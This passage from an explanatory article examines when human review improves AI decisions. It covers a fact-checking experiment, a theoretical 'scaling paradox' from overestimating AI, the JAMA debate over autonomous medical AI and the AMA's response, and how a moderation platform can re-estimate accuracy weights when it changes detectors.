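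The projection may overstate how much people would add. It assumes that they are right on 62% of the statements to which Sol gives 50%, as they were with GPT-4o. But if Sol can't settle a statement with a web search, a person with Google may not be able to either. Also, when the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels, so some of the people who "correct" Sol would only be matching a bad label. Stronger models have appeared since, so the remaining gain from people on this task is probably even smaller.

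### Can a better AI make the results worse?

In the fact-checking experiment, participants saw a calibrated probability for every statement, but most people who work with AI have to guess how good it is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) gives a mathematical model of what happens when they guess wrong.

In the model, a worker sets up a project, the AI attempts it, and the worker reviews the result. More review time catches more errors but leaves time for fewer projects. The expected number of successful projects is

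successes = (1 − e^(−αs − t)) × C / (t + t₀)

where s is the AI's scale, α is how well scale translates into success on this task, t is review time per project, t₀ is set-up time and C is total working time. The AI alone fails with probability e^(−αs). The worker knows s, from the model's version or price for example, but may misjudge α.

Suppose set-up takes 10 minutes, 10 minutes of review catches 63% of the AI's errors, and the worker has eight hours. The table compares a worker who judges the AI correctly with one who thinks α is three times its true value and one who thinks α is a third of its true value.

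| AI alone is right | Successes, correct judgement | Successes, overestimates AI | Successes, underestimates AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.3 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| 10% | 16.1 | 15.5 | 16.0 |
| 20% | 17.1 | 10.9 | 16.9 |
| 30% | 18.5 | 14.4 | 17.9 |
| 50% | 24.0 | 24.0 | 20.7 |

When the AI is right 20% of the time, the worker who overestimates it believes it is right 49% of the time. This worker almost stops reviewing and gets through about 46 projects, but fewer than 11 succeed. The better AI produces a worse result than no AI at all. Qi and Wang call this the scaling paradox and prove that it occurs whenever the overestimate is large enough. Underestimating the AI reduces the benefit of a better model but never reverses it.

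The paradox disappears at 50% in this example because even a well-informed worker should then stop reviewing. This result depends on the model's assumption that a failed project wastes only the time spent on it, so a worker can do better by rushing through many projects and letting half of them fail. A hospital couldn't accept that many failures, and would want careful review to continue long after the point where the worker in the model should stop.

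Employers have their own reason to want more review. In the model, they pay for the AI on every project and the worker doesn't, so employers would prefer fewer projects with more care on each. When the worker overestimates the AI, profit therefore falls even more sharply than successes do. A mild underestimate can increase profit, because it makes the worker more careful. Qi and Wang suggest correcting workers' beliefs or charging them for part of the AI's cost, but warn that the full charge can discourage useful AI use when the AI is expensive.

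Qi and Wang don't test their theoretical model on workers, but they cite evidence that people misjudge AI even after using it. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but still believed the tools had saved them time. Misjudgements may also last because people often learn whether the AI was right only when they follow its advice, and because a new version can arrive before they have understood the old one.

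### Should doctors still check the AI?

The same question has divided medicine. In August 2026 Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla published an opinion article in the medical journal JAMA, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than doctors, with or without AI, on five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They write that having people correct the AI's errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They expect such AI to be ready for some medical work by 2030, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

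Some of the gaps they cite are large. According to epocrates, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for doctors on a subset of them. In 159 simulated consultations, a Google system chose appropriate treatment 90% of the time, compared with 37% for primary care doctors. But nearly all the evidence comes from written or simulated cases, where nobody has to get a clear story from a frightened patient. The article makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone hasn't reliably beaten doctors. Two of the four have a commercial interest in the conclusion, since one runs an AI clinic company and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

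The weakest step in the JAMA article's argument is the inference that AI alone beats the combination because it beats doctors alone. The fact-checking experiment is a counterexample. GPT-4o alone was 73.3% accurate, which was better than people alone. Accuracy was slightly lower, at 72.3%, when people decided every case with its advice, but rose to 74.9% when they decided only the uncertain cases. So the article's argument is good against requiring a doctor to approve every AI diagnosis, but weaker against sending doctors the cases the AI finds hard. The projection for Sol suggests that even sending doctors only the hard cases may soon add little accuracy, although a gain of 0.4 percentage points would still mean four more correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients.

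The American Medical Association rejects the article's conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that performing a diagnostic test isn't the same as practising medicine, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. In the same week the AMA released a framework on doctors' role in the age of AI. Its five "enduring responsibilities" of physicians include preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgement and overseeing the responsible use of technology. AMA delegates had already adopted the principle in June that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker.

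Whyte's reply mostly changes the question from who diagnoses more accurately to what a doctor is for. It's a fair point, because patients need someone to examine them, explain the options and take responsibility. But a doctor could do all of that without the power to overrule the AI's diagnosis, so the reply doesn't show that the doctor's opinion should count when the two disagree. The association also represents the people whose jobs are at stake. To settle the dispute, researchers need to run trials with real patients, comparing AI alone, doctors who review every case and doctors who review only uncertain ones.

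### Why do the weights need re-estimating?

A platform that replaces its detector has to check its weights again, starting with calibration. Agarwal and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's raw scores into 200 groups and replaced each score with the share of true statements in its group. A new model needs a new conversion table, because a raw score of 90% may correspond to a different share of true statements. Changing how the same model is asked can also matter. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 67.5% when the researchers asked it to state a probability instead of reading one from its internal word probabilities. Recalibrating takes fairly little work, since it needs labelled cases but no new human judgements.

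The harder part is finding out how accurate people are on the cases they still get with the new model. Suppose the old detector had low confidence on a fifth of posts, and the moderator was right on 80% of those. The new one has low confidence on only 5%, mostly posts with missing context. If the detector is right on 65% of these and she is right on 60%, sending them to her lowers accuracy, even though it was sensible to send her the old detector's low-confidence posts.

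To check this, the platform needs answers she gave before seeing any AI output. It can reuse them for every later model by running the model on the same posts and comparing its answers with hers. Answers she gave after seeing the old detector's score aren't safe to reuse.

When people in the experiment worked without AI, each judgement took about 48 seconds, so collecting 1,000 would take around 13 hours. At 35 cents per correct answer, the accuracy bonuses would come to about $240, on top of base pay and the lottery. Moderators and doctors cost more per hour, and a doctor may need far longer for each case. Collecting these judgements doesn't have to reduce accuracy, because the platform can record the person's answer, then reveal the AI's and decide as usual.

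The platform can use such a sample to measure how accurate people are without help, how often they correct the AI's errors and whether seeing its answers improves their own. By repeating it regularly, the platform can also detect a loss of skill. Agarwal and colleagues needed unaided judgements to distinguish their participants' overconfidence from distrust of the AI.

As the AI improves, a larger sample is needed to estimate the share of its errors that the moderator corrects. If the detector is right on 90% of posts, a random sample of 1,000 posts contains about 100 of its errors. If the moderator corrects 80% of them, the estimate of that share has a standard error of 4 percentage points. If the detector is right on 98% of posts, a sample of that size contains only about 20 errors, and the standard error rises to 9 points. Reducing it to 4 points again takes 5,000 posts, or about 67 hours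 at the same speed.

The platform can reduce this by concentrating on posts where the old and new detectors give different answers. Where they give the same answer, the moderator's independent record against the old detector still applies. The platform should also keep adding recent posts, because both slang and moderators change.
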